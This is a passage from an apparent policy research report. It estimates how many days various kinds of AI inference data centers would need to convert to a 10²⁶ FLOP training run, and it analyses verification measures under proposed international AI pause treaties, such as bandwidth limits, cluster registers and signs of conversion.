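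Otherwise the owner has to clear out a hall that is already in use. Meta did this to build a cluster of 129,000 H100s in five neighboring buildings that had been running live services. *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports an account of the work by Meta's Yee Jiun Song. Crews moved thousands of racks weighing about 1,000 pounds each. Meta redesigned its loading docks, built new robots to carry the racks and developed packaging that didn't need crates. It also quadrupled the network capacity, which meant replacing fiber inside the buildings and digging trenches between them. The work took "a matter of months", and Meta doesn't give a more exact figure.

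This is the closest public precedent for consolidation, but Meta had the easier task in one respect. It was clearing space for a new cluster, while a converter would also have to disconnect working AI racks elsewhere, ship them and connect them again. The difficulty depends on the type of rack:

| Moving 100,000 GPUs | Racks of GPUs | What the new hall needs |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16 to a rack | 6,250 | Air cooling, about 18 kW per rack |
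| GB200s, 36 to a rack | 2,800 | Liquid cooling or 5,600 side racks, about 50 kW per rack |

There are more H100 racks, but they could go into many ordinary data centers. Before moving liquid-cooled racks, technicians have to disconnect the coolant lines as well as the cables. In Meta's design, they also have to separate pairs of racks that share a scale-up network. Ardestani and colleagues considered moving GPU racks within their own site to balance its power supply and rejected the idea as "not practical", because it would disrupt operations and require a lot of new fiber. But the move would have gained them only a few percent more power, and a government that wanted a prohibited model would have a much stronger reason to accept the disruption.

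Moving chips also takes more capacity away from customers than converting them in place. The moved chips stop serving customers, and so does any equipment the owner removed to make room for them. The old sites are left with power and cooling but no chips. Low-communication training avoids these problems, so moving makes most sense when the sites are too small or too poorly connected to train a copy of the model, and when a suitable hall is about to open anyway.

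### Construction and start-up records

Records for building AI data centers measure different things, so the table gives the start and end points of each. The first two come from NVIDIA (2024) and the next two from Epoch AI's timeline for Colossus 1. The time for Meta's tents comes from *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* (Tom's Hardware). The 150-day figure is Epoch AI's default for estimating opening dates, and the range for gigawatt sites comes from its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

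| Project | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Work on an existing factory | 100,000 GPUs online | 122 days |
| Colossus 1 | First rack on the floor | Training begins | 19 days |
| Colossus 1 | 25,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 22 days |
| Colossus 1 | 100,000 GPUs | 200,000 GPUs | 168 days |
| Meta's tents in Ohio | Construction begins | Tents finished | About 3 months |
| Large US sites | Roof finished | First operation | 150 days |
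| Gigawatt sites | Construction begins | 1 gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years |

The 122 days given for building Colossus seem about right. Musk announced on 2 September 2024 that it had come online, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia Spectrum-X Ethernet bolsters Colossus prowess*. That was 131 days after the first visible work, which Epoch AI dates to 24 April. xAI saved a lot of time by using a former Electrolux factory. Nvidia says that systems of this size typically take many months to years.

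The 19 days probably don't cover the whole cluster. If they had ended on 2 September, the first rack would have arrived on 14 August. But Epoch AI estimates that the site already had 25,000 H100s running on 11 August. Most likely, training began on the first part of the cluster while crews were still installing the rest. Nvidia doesn't say how many GPUs the first job used.

The later stages matter most for a conversion because an inference site already has a roof, power and cooling. Between 11 August and 2 September, xAI added about 3,400 GPUs a day. At that pace, an owner could install 100,000 relocated GPUs in a month, provided the hall was ready and the racks arrived on time. Most owners would probably take longer, because xAI was installing new machines with help from Nvidia and other suppliers.

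Meta's five tents, each about 125,000 square feet, show how fast a company can put up the shell of a building. Ordinary buildings at the same site took two to three years. Tom's Hardware dates the start of construction to April 2026, but Meta was already describing tents there in September 2025, so these may be additional ones or the date may be wrong. A finished tent still has to be fitted out and filled with racks. If that takes Epoch AI's usual 150 days, the cluster would start operating about eight months after construction begins. Meta shortens the work by using prefabricated power and cooling units and omitting backup diesel generators, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). Omitting the generators is reasonable for training, which can restart from a checkpoint after a power cut.

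Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* lists 471 megawatts for computing at the whole site, called Prometheus, and computing power equal to 536,000 H100s. Epoch AI's earlier figure was much higher, at 760,000. The lower figure is still almost five times what a 30-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs, so the one to 3.6 years that gigawatt sites take would apply only to a much larger project.

### Commissioning

Commissioning a new site starts with the building, when the grid connection, electrical equipment and cooling all run together for the first time, according to ambitioncapital. It says OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had outages lasting several days in its first winter. An inference site is past this stage, but its equipment may never have been exposed to the power swings of training.

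The chips have a similar head start. Operators put new servers through burn-in, running them at full load so that weak parts fail before real work begins. Servers that have handled customer requests for months have already lost many of their weak parts. But inference may hardly use the links between distant racks, so it tests them poorly. It also makes slow machines hard to notice, because a slow GPU delays only the requests its own group is handling. Moving the racks would undo some of the head start by disturbing cables and connectors.

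Engineers test the servers one by one, then the links between them, then larger and larger groups. Meta learned why this matters in 2022, when it had to go from training jobs on 128 GPUs to jobs on 2,000 and then 4,000 within a few weeks. Jobs that failed too often made no progress. Meta and its partners eventually cut the rate of interruptions by a factor of about 50, though Meta doesn't say how long this took. By late 2023, it had two clusters of 24,000 H100s each for models such as Llama 3.

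A rough formula shows how much difference this can make:

share of time lost = (half the time between checkpoints + restart time) / time between interruptions

On average, each failure loses half a checkpoint interval of work plus the time to restart. The table assumes 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, a checkpoint every 10 minutes and restarts that take 10 minutes. The failure rates are hypothetical.

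| Failures per server per year | Time between interruptions | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 minutes | Almost all |
| 1 | 42 minutes | 36% |
| 0.1 | 7 hours | 4% |

With 10 failures per server per year, the next failure usually comes before the cluster has finished restarting. Each server would still run for more than a month between failures, which is acceptable for inference. Engineers can also shorten the restart. Cutting it from 10 minutes to two would reduce the loss in the middle row from 36 percent to 17.

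Slow machines can be harder to find than broken ones. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) notes that overheating GPUs, congested links and overloaded processors can cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. If each of the 12,500 servers were slow for just one hour a year, at least one would be slow about three-quarters of the time. If a slow server lost 20 percent of its speed, the whole run would lose about 15 percent, because all the others wait for it. Power limits can also slow some servers more than others, so when part of Meta's site nears its limit, the control software lowers the power of all the GPUs there slightly instead of throttling a few heavily.

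Commissioning ends with tuning, in which engineers adjust how the model is divided, how the servers exchange data and how much power each GPU may use. Meta initially limited its GB200s to 960 watts. After measuring real jobs, it raised the limit to 1,020 watts, which made training 2 to 3 percent faster. Such gains are small, but an owner new to large-scale training would have many to find.

The date of a cluster's first training step is weak evidence of when it will reach high utilization. Nvidia reported that Colossus 1's network maintained 95 percent data throughput while training Grok, but that figure doesn't measure how much useful arithmetic the GPUs did. xAI's whole fleet later had a reported utilization of only 11 percent.

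But an owner can start the training run before commissioning ends. The cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents, for example, needs 67 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at 35 percent utilization. Suppose commissioning takes 30 days, and utilization rises steadily from 5 to 35 percent over that time. If the owner waits for commissioning to end, the model is ready on day 97. If training runs throughout, the cluster does as much work in those 30 days as it would in 17 days at 35 percent, and the model is ready on day 80. The real saving would be smaller, because engineers would sometimes have to stop the run for tests.

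## Conversion times for five kinds of site

Nobody seems to have published estimates of how long an inference site takes to convert, so the times below are original. All five sites are converted for the same training run, which uses 10²⁶ FLOP on 50,000 Nvidia GB300s (equivalent to about 125,000 H100s). The low time is for a prepared owner that has the parts in stock and meets no surprises, and the high time is for an unprepared company that buys what it needs on the open market.

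| Input | Low | High | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 27 days (35% utilization) | 47 days (20%) | How many chips a frontier training run needs |
| Adapting the software | Done in advance | 21 days | Which inference chips can train a model |
| Getting network parts | In stock | 365 days | The network that training needs and what inference sites have |
| Installing the network | 8 days | 31 days | The network that training needs and what inference sites have |
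| Installing 50,000 GPUs | 15 days | 84 days | Power, cooling, moving hardware and commissioning |
| Preparing a hall | Ready | 240 days | Power, cooling, moving hardware and commissioning |
| Tests and tuning | 4 days | 30 days | Power, cooling, moving hardware and commissioning |

These inputs are rough. The estimates give exact days only so that readers can check the addition.

### A large campus with a training network

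1. Drain customer traffic and reassign the servers (1 to 2 days).
2. Adapt the training software (up to 21 days). At the same time, test servers and links in small groups (2 to 14 days) and copy in the training data.
3. Test and tune the whole cluster (2 to 21 days).

Conversion takes 5 days (1 + 2 + 2) for a prepared owner and 44 days (2 + 21 + 21) for an unprepared one, who has to wait for the software.

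The evidence for the last step comes from new clusters. *Three Weeks in Batam*, by an engineer who writes as rikkisnah, describes having three weeks to test, repair and launch a site with GB200s for Oracle's cloud. *What Comes Next*, from the GPU cluster rental company CoreWeave, mentions a two-week run to simulate production. It warns that a cluster can pass every benchmark and still lose hours to interruptions or to a checkpoint that silently failed to save. Serving customers has already exposed many of an inference site's faults, so three weeks seems long enough for most owners. Two days is realistic only for an owner that has recently run jobs of this size on the same machines.

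Campuses this large hold much of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that 86 tracked sites had an estimated 44 percent of it. If 31 to 42 million H100-equivalents are running worldwide, those sites average 160,000 to 215,000, more than this training run needs.

### Capable chips with thin links between racks

1. Get transceivers, switches and cables (up to 365 days). In the meantime, the site can keep serving customers while engineers adapt the software and test single racks.
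2. Install a reduced network (8 days) or a full one (31 days).
3. Test the new links and the whole cluster (10 to 30 days).

The total is 18 to 426 days, and waiting for parts accounts for 86 percent of the high figure. Estimates of the shortage differ. McKinsey's *Opportunities in networking optics* forecasts that production of 800-gigabit transceivers will fall 40 to 60 percent short of demand through 2027. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* puts demand for high-speed optics about 30 percent above supply, a shortfall of about 23 percent of demand.

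An owner that can't get parts could train over the links it has, with each of the 695 racks as a separate DiLoCo replica. That takes 3.6 times as much compute, by the formula based on Epoch AI's estimate, so the run would last 96 to 168 days. The owner could start it within 5 to 44 days, so the breakout time would be 101 to 212 days. This may be optimistic, because the formula is applied here to far more replicas than anyone has tested on a large model. The model also has to fit in one rack, which limits it to roughly a trillion weights.

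On these figures, a new network is worth waiting for only if the parts arrive within about two to three and a half months. An owner could also start training over the slow links and switch to the new network when it is ready. Some frontend networks aren't very slow. With the slower of the two in Cisco's design, the 27-day run would take about 45 days, so a prepared owner could finish in 50 days without buying anything.

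### Several campuses joined by fiber

Suppose the 50,000 GPUs are at five campuses, each with a good internal network.

1. Convert every campus at the same time (5 to 44 days). In parallel, get optical equipment for the ends of the fiber (up to 15 months, or 456 days).
2. Connect the campuses and test them together (3 to 21 days).

That adds up to 8 days if the equipment is already in place and 477 days if it isn't. Ciena, a major supplier, was "essentially sold out" for the coming quarter when it reported its fiscal 2025 results, according to Fierce Network's *Ciena’s optical orders soar*. Three of the largest cloud companies had already ordered links from Ciena for training across sites, in deals worth "hundreds of millions" each. Those three are presumably closest to the 8-day estimate.

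Few owners would wait 15 months, because DiLoCo works over ordinary links and five replicas need only about 1.4 times as much compute. With DiLoCo, the run would take 37 to 64 days, and breakout would take 45 to 129 days. SpaceX's trouble in Memphis suggests that 129 days may be too low, since three weeks of joint testing may not be enough if the campuses have mismatched equipment.

### Small sites whose racks move to one hall

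1. Prepare the hall (up to 240 days). At the same time, order network parts (up to 365 days), and disconnect and ship the first racks (7 days).
2. Install the racks, with crews cabling each row as it fills up (15 days at the fastest pace).
3. Finish the cabling (4 to 31 days).
4. Test the cluster (14 to 30 days).

With an empty hall and parts in stock, this takes 7 + 15 + 4 + 14 = 40 days. On the high side, the network is again the slowest chain, at 365 + 31 + 30 = 426 days. The racks could stand in the new hall for months before the switches arrive. If the parts were in stock but the hall wasn't built, the total would be about 270 days, with 90 for the shell, 150 for fitting it out and 30 for tests. Epoch AI already counts rack installation and network integration in the 150 days.

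The 15-day figure is based on the pace at which xAI installed most of the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1. The next 100,000 took longer. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives 92 days and Epoch AI's timeline implies 168, so 50,000 GPUs would take 46 to 84 days at those rates. xAI also writes that others had told it to expect 24 months for a project it finished in 122 days, so conventional estimates can be six times too high. But xAI started with an existing factory and, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*, filled it with standardized blocks of servers, cooling and network equipment.

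If the owner left the racks in place and made each one a DiLoCo replica, the breakout time would be 104 to 233 days. Moving the racks is faster only if the owner has both the hall and the network parts.

### Sites filled with inference-only chips

Such a site can contribute a building with power and cooling, but its owner needs new accelerators.

1. Get 50,000 GPUs or their equivalent (14 to 548 days). At the same time, clear out the old racks, adapt power and cooling, and get network parts.
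2. Install the GPUs and the network (19 to 84 days).
3. Test the cluster (14 to 30 days).

The total is 47 to 662 days. The high figure is based on a delivery time of 18 months, the longest infrastructure delay that companies now report.

A government with power over a chip supplier could get accelerators much sooner. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. These are equivalent to 2 million H100s, so the 125,000 H100 equivalents needed for this run are less than six days of shipments. But those chips could go into any hall with enough electricity, so a government would choose a site full of inference-only chips only if it had nowhere better. Without new accelerators, the site can still generate rollouts for a core cluster elsewhere, but it can't train a model.

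### The results in one table

| Starting point | Slowest chain | Conversion time | Breakout time | Breakout time without new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus with a training network | Software, then whole-cluster tests | 5–44 days | 32–91 days | 32–91 days |
| Thin links between racks | Parts, installation, tests | 18–426 days | 45–473 days | 101–212 days |
| Campuses joined by fiber | Optical equipment, joint tests | 8–477 days | 35–524 days | 45–129 days |
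| Racks moved to one hall | Hall and racks (low) or network parts (high), then tests | 40–426 days | 67–473 days | 104–233 days |
| Inference-only chips | New accelerators, installation, tests | 47–662 days | 74–709 days | Not possible |

Breakout time here is conversion time plus 27 to 47 days for the training run, and the last column uses the longer runs that DiLoCo requires. Starting the run during commissioning could save up to about two weeks.

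An owner in a hurry would take whichever route was faster. At sites with capable chips, breakout would then take between one and about eight months, even if the owner couldn't buy any parts. Waits of a year or more apply only to owners that insist on a proper network or have no chips to train on.

Training a more ambitious model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 134 days on a well-connected campus at 35 percent utilization. That is longer than recent large runs, such as the one for Llama 3, which took up to 90 days according to a comment by an Epoch AI researcher on the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*. Epoch AI considers runs longer than about nine months uneconomic because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. With 695 replicas, the run would take 16 months, so the owner would need more chips or a better network.

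### What moves the answer most

The site with thin links shows the effect of each assumption best. The table starts from its high estimate and makes one change at a time:

| Change | Conversion time | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 days | 473 days |
| Network parts in stock | 61 days | 108 days |
| A government gets the parts in 14 days | 75 days | 122 days |
| The owner secretly installs the network and adapts the software | 32 days | 79 days |
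| The owner keeps the existing links and accepts low utilization | 44 days | 212 days |

Stocking spare parts saves the most time for the least effort. A network for 50,000 GPUs costs a few hundred million dollars, and the parts can sit in a warehouse until the order to convert comes. Secret preparation saves a little more time by also installing the network before the order. Much of this work might not look suspicious, because fast networks also have legitimate uses in inference.

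Priority over customers lets a government get parts and halls that a company would have to wait for, and lets it override contracts. A company might have to give notice before taking back machines it has rented out, as SpaceX does with Anthropic. A 90-day notice period would lengthen the conversion of a well-connected campus from 5 days to 95.

Accepting low utilization is most useful to owners of large fleets, because 500,000 H100-equivalents would finish this run in 23 days even at 10 percent utilization.

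### Finke's four months' notice

The closest published figures are construction times, not conversion times. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the fastest frontier build so far at around four months and the fastest planned gigawatt site at 12 months. Finke uses the first figure to recommend letting a country leave such an agreement on four months' notice. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data center for them. Members need time to stay ahead, so they shouldn't have to wait longer to leave than the construction takes.

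Four months is therefore the longest a member should have to wait if the outsider has to build. If the outsider already had a large inference campus with a training network, it could finish a model in 32 to 91 days, before a member that gave notice on the first day was allowed to start training. By Finke's reasoning, the notice period would then have to be shorter.

Members that stay in the agreement have the opposite interest, because they want warning before a departing country finishes its model. That country could convert its sites during the four-month notice period, start training on the day it left and have a model 27 to 47 days later. The other members would get about five months' warning, provided it obeyed the rules until it left. If it cheated, it might finish before the notice period ended. Another proposed agreement has a 12-month notice period, which is longer than every estimate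 in the table for conversions that need no new hardware.

Past treaties have set a wide range of notice periods for withdrawal. The START nuclear arms treaty required six months, New START three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years. A four-month period is at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that Finke cites.

### Gan's shrinking response window

Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower can advance in secret by two means:

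follower's speed = own research + δ × capability gap

The second term is diffusion, in which the follower picks up methods the leader has developed. In Gan's calibration, δ is 10.6 percent a month, and diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so catching up with a leader that has stopped takes 12 months, twice the original lag.

During the pause, neither country's capability changes, but both keep adding compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with its square root, so a secret advance takes less time the later it starts. It takes 12 months if it starts when the pause does, 8.61 months if it starts a year into the pause, and 5.74 months if it starts two years in. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program.

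The critical value of 6.89 months comes from what cheating and monitoring are worth. In arbitrary units, Gan gives each country 2.5 for keeping to the pause, 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 for an open race, which is also what a cheater gets if the other side catches it in time. Cheating stops paying when the chance of getting caught reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32 percent. If inspectors make m discoveries a month on average, then:

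chance of detection in time = 1 − e^(−m × window)

A 32 percent chance of detection requires m × window = 0.383, so a shorter window needs more monitoring. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m units, and the pause is worth only 1.5 units more than a race. Neither country will accept more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month, so the window has to be at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. The window falls below that in month 18.9 of the pause. Even before then, a country that cheated despite the odds would succeed 68 percent of the time.

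How long the pause can last depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last until month 31.8, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the pause can't start. Two countries closer in compute have less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the assumed cost.

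Gan's chips move between customers and research with no delay, so the model has no conversion step. Adding one gives:

window = catch-up time + violator's conversion time − responder's restart time

If both countries have turned their training clusters over to customers, the responder has to convert too. Equal conversion times cancel out, so slow conversion helps only if the violator takes longer. If the violator has prepared and needs 5 days, while the responder has kept to the spirit of the agreement and needs 44, the window shrinks by 1.3 months. Interpolating between Gan's results for restart delays of one and two months then puts the end of the pause at about month 14 instead of month 18.9. If the violator instead needed two months longer than the responder, the pause could last until about month 28.

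Six months is also a fast doubling time for the world as a whole, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the figure for new computing capacity at nine months. When Gan halves the doubling time to three months, the end of the pause moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If the date responds in the same proportion to slower growth, a nine-month doubling time would move the end of the pause to about month 26. But Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, or doubling every six months, so Gan's assumption may suit a leading developer.

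Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reaches a more alarming result for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause between the United States and China. Compute would grow a hundredfold by 2033, and the project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an AI-driven burst of research about five times as fast. A burst that would have lasted a year would then take two weeks. Under Gan's square-root rule, the same growth in compute would make research 10 times as fast rather than 25, and the burst would take five weeks. Having to convert inference data centers might not slow the burst much, because a lot of the work is inference.

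The 6.89-month figure itself doesn't apply to the table of conversion times, because Gan measures how long a country that is behind needs to catch up through research, while the table covers one training run by an owner that already has a tested design. If finishing that run were enough to gain a decisive lead, a well-connected campus would leave one to three months to respond, which is well below Gan's critical value from the first day of a pause.

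The mechanism also applies here. If the fleet grows 2.6-fold a year, a run that would take 27 days today would take 10 days a year from now and four days two years from now. Gan's catch-up time shrinks toward zero in the same way, but breakout time shrinks toward the conversion time, because draining, testing and tuning a cluster doesn't get faster just because the fleet has grown.

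## Limits that lengthen conversion and signs that reveal it

As fleets grow and training runs get shorter, conversion takes up a larger share of the breakout time. Governments that tolerate inference can gain time by making conversion slower, and they can use that time better if they notice a conversion early. Most proposals focus on the network, because training needs much more network capacity than text inference does.

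### From fixed sets to bandwidth limits

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed the "Fixed Set", a small group of chips that have fast links to each other but that a buyer can't easily connect to other chips. A company could fill a data center with these sets and use them to serve customers, but it would probably have to replace the chips to train a frontier model. Manufacturers can build this limit only into new chips, so it wouldn't affect the millions already running.

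Scher and Thiergart apply the idea to existing chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Operators would group accelerators into pods of about 128 with fast internal links, and connect the pods through equipment with a physical switch. One setting would limit the connection between pods to 1 megabit per second, and the other would allow a normal speed, such as 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch without seeing any code, weights or data.

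Their example is Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, on a pod of 128 H100s:

gradients = 405 billion × 2 bytes / 6.2 seconds = 131 gigabytes per second

tokens = 40,000 per second × 17 bits = 85 kilobytes per second

The gradients need 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as the tokens. The suggested limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second is slightly more than the tokens need. At that speed, one ordinary exchange of gradients would take 75 days, in a run whose steps normally take six seconds. Loading the model for inference would also take 75 days, so operators would need the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Some would also have to rearrange their serving. DeepSeek's decoding groups, for example, had 144 GPUs in 2025, slightly too many for such a pod.

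Scher and Thiergart think engineers could have the equipment ready in under two years. They think governments could easily lift the limit if large training runs became safe, but that a country could break it just as easily if its priorities changed. They cite the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran as an example of such a change.

### A prototype with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whose bandwidth calculations for DeepSeek-R1 appear earlier in this report, also tested the idea on real hardware and published the results in July 2026. They linked two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs, over 100-gigabit Ethernet. A small program on each machine counted the data passing between them and sent the totals to a database, which raised an alarm if traffic stayed too high.

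| Job | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Training two small language models | 2–3 GB per second |
| Answering text requests | About 10 kB per second |
| Generating one image every two seconds | Up to about 700 kB per second |
| Generating five-second videos | Under 1 MB per second, with long pauses |

They suggest an alarm at 1 megabyte per second, eight times Scher and Thiergart's suggested limit, and a second alarm at 2 gigabytes in an hour. Low-communication training makes all such limits less effective, although the alarm did detect the one example they tried.

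Image generation comes much closer to the limit than text does. Producing one image every two seconds takes 700 kilobytes per second, or about 1.4 megabytes per image, so a limit of 1 megabyte per second allows fewer than one image per second. An hour at the peak rate would also set off the 2-gigabyte alarm. A commercial rack could produce images far faster than this, so inspectors would have to set a separate limit for each kind of service. They could set a higher one for images, because even 100 megabytes per second is less than a thousandth of what R1's gradients need.

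The test didn't include the hardest case, in which prefill and decoding run on separate machines and the KV cache has to cross the network. A strict limit would force operators to keep both stages inside one pod.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list other weaknesses:

- The monitor is software on the owner's own machines, so the owner controls what it reports. They call this version "trivially spoofable".
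- Four GPUs and small models tell us little about production clusters, which combine several kinds of parallelism.
- Loading a model exceeds the limit, so the rules need an exception for it.
- They didn't test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

The prototype therefore confirms the gap between training and text inference but provides little evidence about security. Aaron Scher had proposed the limit and supervised the project, so the prototype isn't fully independent support for it. At about the same time, the engineering firm Amodo built a separate prototype with the limiter on dedicated network processors.

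### Plan A's inference-only sites

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, its recommendations for the United States and China, in July 2026. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarizes it in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and put them all in licensed data centers, which Alexander calls "whitesites", that each side could audit. Training would continue under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together.

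Under the plan, operators would physically remove the backend network at sites meant only for inference. They could rewrite their serving software so that heavy traffic stays inside each rack. These sites also need a limit on the frontend network, because a frontend like the faster one in Cisco's design could just about carry the gradients of a model the size of R1. That limit may matter more than removing the backend.

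The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. If they slowed training on those chips by a factor of 100, the located chips together could train about as fast as an unrestricted 1 percent of all existing chips. The missing 1.5 percent would then be the larger threat, so slowing the located chips further would achieve little.

That remainder of 1.5 percent would be 470,000 to 630,000 of the 31 to 42 million H100-equivalents now running worldwide, at least four times what a 30-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. The project calculates that a hidden program of this relative size would still take over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Both figures could be right, since training one model at today's frontier is a much smaller task.

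Plan A assumes that auditors would notice if anyone reinstalled the backend networks. The parts might be nearby, because permitted training sites in the same country would use them.

### A register of every cluster

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of a much stricter treaty, led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP run used in this report's examples, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Customers could continue to use existing models.

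The treaty would cover any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, so a single rack of 72 GB200s would count. Within 120 days, each country would have to move all such clusters into declared sites and register their location, chip types, quantities and interconnects. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would stay on site and could limit the bandwidth between chips or order an operator to switch off any chips they couldn't verify.

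A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its covered clusters and chip-making equipment. A country that complied would have nothing left to convert, so conversion time matters mainly if a country cheats while still a member, or gives notice and then refuses to surrender its chips.

The 50,000 GB300s that need 27 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would pass the low threshold of 10²⁴ in six and a half hours, so nearly all the warning of cheating would have to come during conversion. The resulting model would be far below today's frontier, but other members would know that the limit had failed.

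Under the dispute procedure, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. A prepared owner could convert a well-connected campus in those five days. Other members can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. But the executive council has to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The permanent inspectors at declared sites don't need the council's approval.

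Scher and colleagues argue that moving chips into fewer sites makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. However, it could also speed up a later conversion. An owner of many small sites would first have to gather the racks, which takes at least 40 days by the earlier estimates. If governments had already gathered them in halls with good networks, conversion could take as little as five days.

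### How long a limit takes to undo

The table applies the earlier estimates to a site with 50,000 general accelerators. It assumes the owner has decided to break the agreement openly.

| Limit | What the owner has to restore | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Software cap | A setting | 5–44 days |
| Physical switch | The switch position | 5–44 days |
| Backend removed, parts in storage | Installation and tests | 18–61 days |
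| Backend destroyed, government gets new parts in 14 days | Parts, installation and tests | 32–75 days |
| Backend destroyed, company buys new parts | Parts, installation and tests | Up to 426 days |
| Chips in fixed sets | New accelerators, installation and tests | 47–662 days |

A software cap adds almost nothing to conversion time. Installing one takes one engineer a couple of weeks, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, and removing one should take minutes or hours. The physical switch is just as quick to reverse. Both could still be useful as alarms if inspectors can trust the readings. They might also slow the conversion a little, because a backend network that has carried almost no traffic for a year could have unnoticed faults.

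Removing the network adds weeks to conversion, but how many depends on what happens to the parts. If the owner keeps them in a warehouse next door, the site could be ready in 18 days. Inspectors could store the parts abroad or destroy them, though a government with priority over suppliers could still replace them quickly. Rivals would also want equal treatment, because in Gan's model slow conversion lengthens a pause only if the violator takes longer to convert than the responding country does.

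### Outward signs of conversion

Large data centers are hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing hardware is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it requires so much space and equipment. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Telling from outside whether a site has switched from inference to training is much harder than finding it.

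The next table estimates how much time a rival would have between each sign and a finished model, based on the earlier run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each row assumes the conversion includes that row's step.

| Sign | When it appears | Time left | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for optics | Before any installation | Up to 473 days | Ordinary expansion |
| Construction of a hall | When work begins | About 10 months | Any new data center |
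| Racks leaving small sites | At the first shipment | At least 67 days | Replacement of old chips |
| Lost customer service | On the first day or two | About 30–90 days | Outage, cyberattack or high demand |
| Changed power draw | At the first whole-cluster tests | 29–68 days | New chips, cooling work or permitted jobs |

The earliest signs are the easiest to miss, and some conversions don't produce them. An owner who already has the parts in stock doesn't need to order them. An order for a full backend network would be too small a share of world shipments to stand out, unless suppliers had to report their customers. Satellite images can show a new hall or cooling plant, but not technicians laying cable inside an existing building.

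Lost service reveals a conversion more clearly when the owner is small. A company with only 50,000 GPUs would have to stop serving customers. If half of OpenAI's fleet was serving customers at the end of 2025, the same conversion would have taken about a seventh of its inference capacity, and users might have noticed only slower replies or tighter usage limits. Such signs can mislead, since a rival could have mistaken Anthropic's tighter limits at busy hours in 2026 for the start of a conversion.

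Power readings come late but relate more directly to training. Operators can smooth out the swings that training causes, so a steady draw doesn't rule it out. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could expose a capable state that was trying to hide a run. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to an operator's code so the inspectors can record the power readings from permitted jobs and compare later readings with them.

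A rival who relied on one sign would raise many false alarms. Suppose that one large site in 1,000 is converting in a given month, and that a certain sign appears at 90 percent of converting sites and 5 percent of the others:

chance of conversion = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

Three independent signs of the same quality would raise the chance to 85 percent, but real signs are rarely independent. An operator that is only replacing old servers also orders optics, ships racks out, interrupts service and changes the site's power draw. Under a deterrence regime like MAIM, in which rivals may sabotage or bomb a data center, mistaking this replacement for a conversion could start a war.

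Inspectors inside a site would have better evidence, because they could see crews installing switches and detect the rise in traffic between racks at the first joint test. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also recommends checking which accelerators and network parts are connected. A register updated every 90 days would be too slow on its own, because a campus could convert and finish training its model between updates. If a government expelled the inspectors, that would be an early and fairly clear warning of conversion.

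Workers may give the earliest warning of a conversion. Adapting the training software can take weeks, and installing a large network would occupy a crew of hundreds. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would have members protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.

### Objections on trust, secrecy and cost

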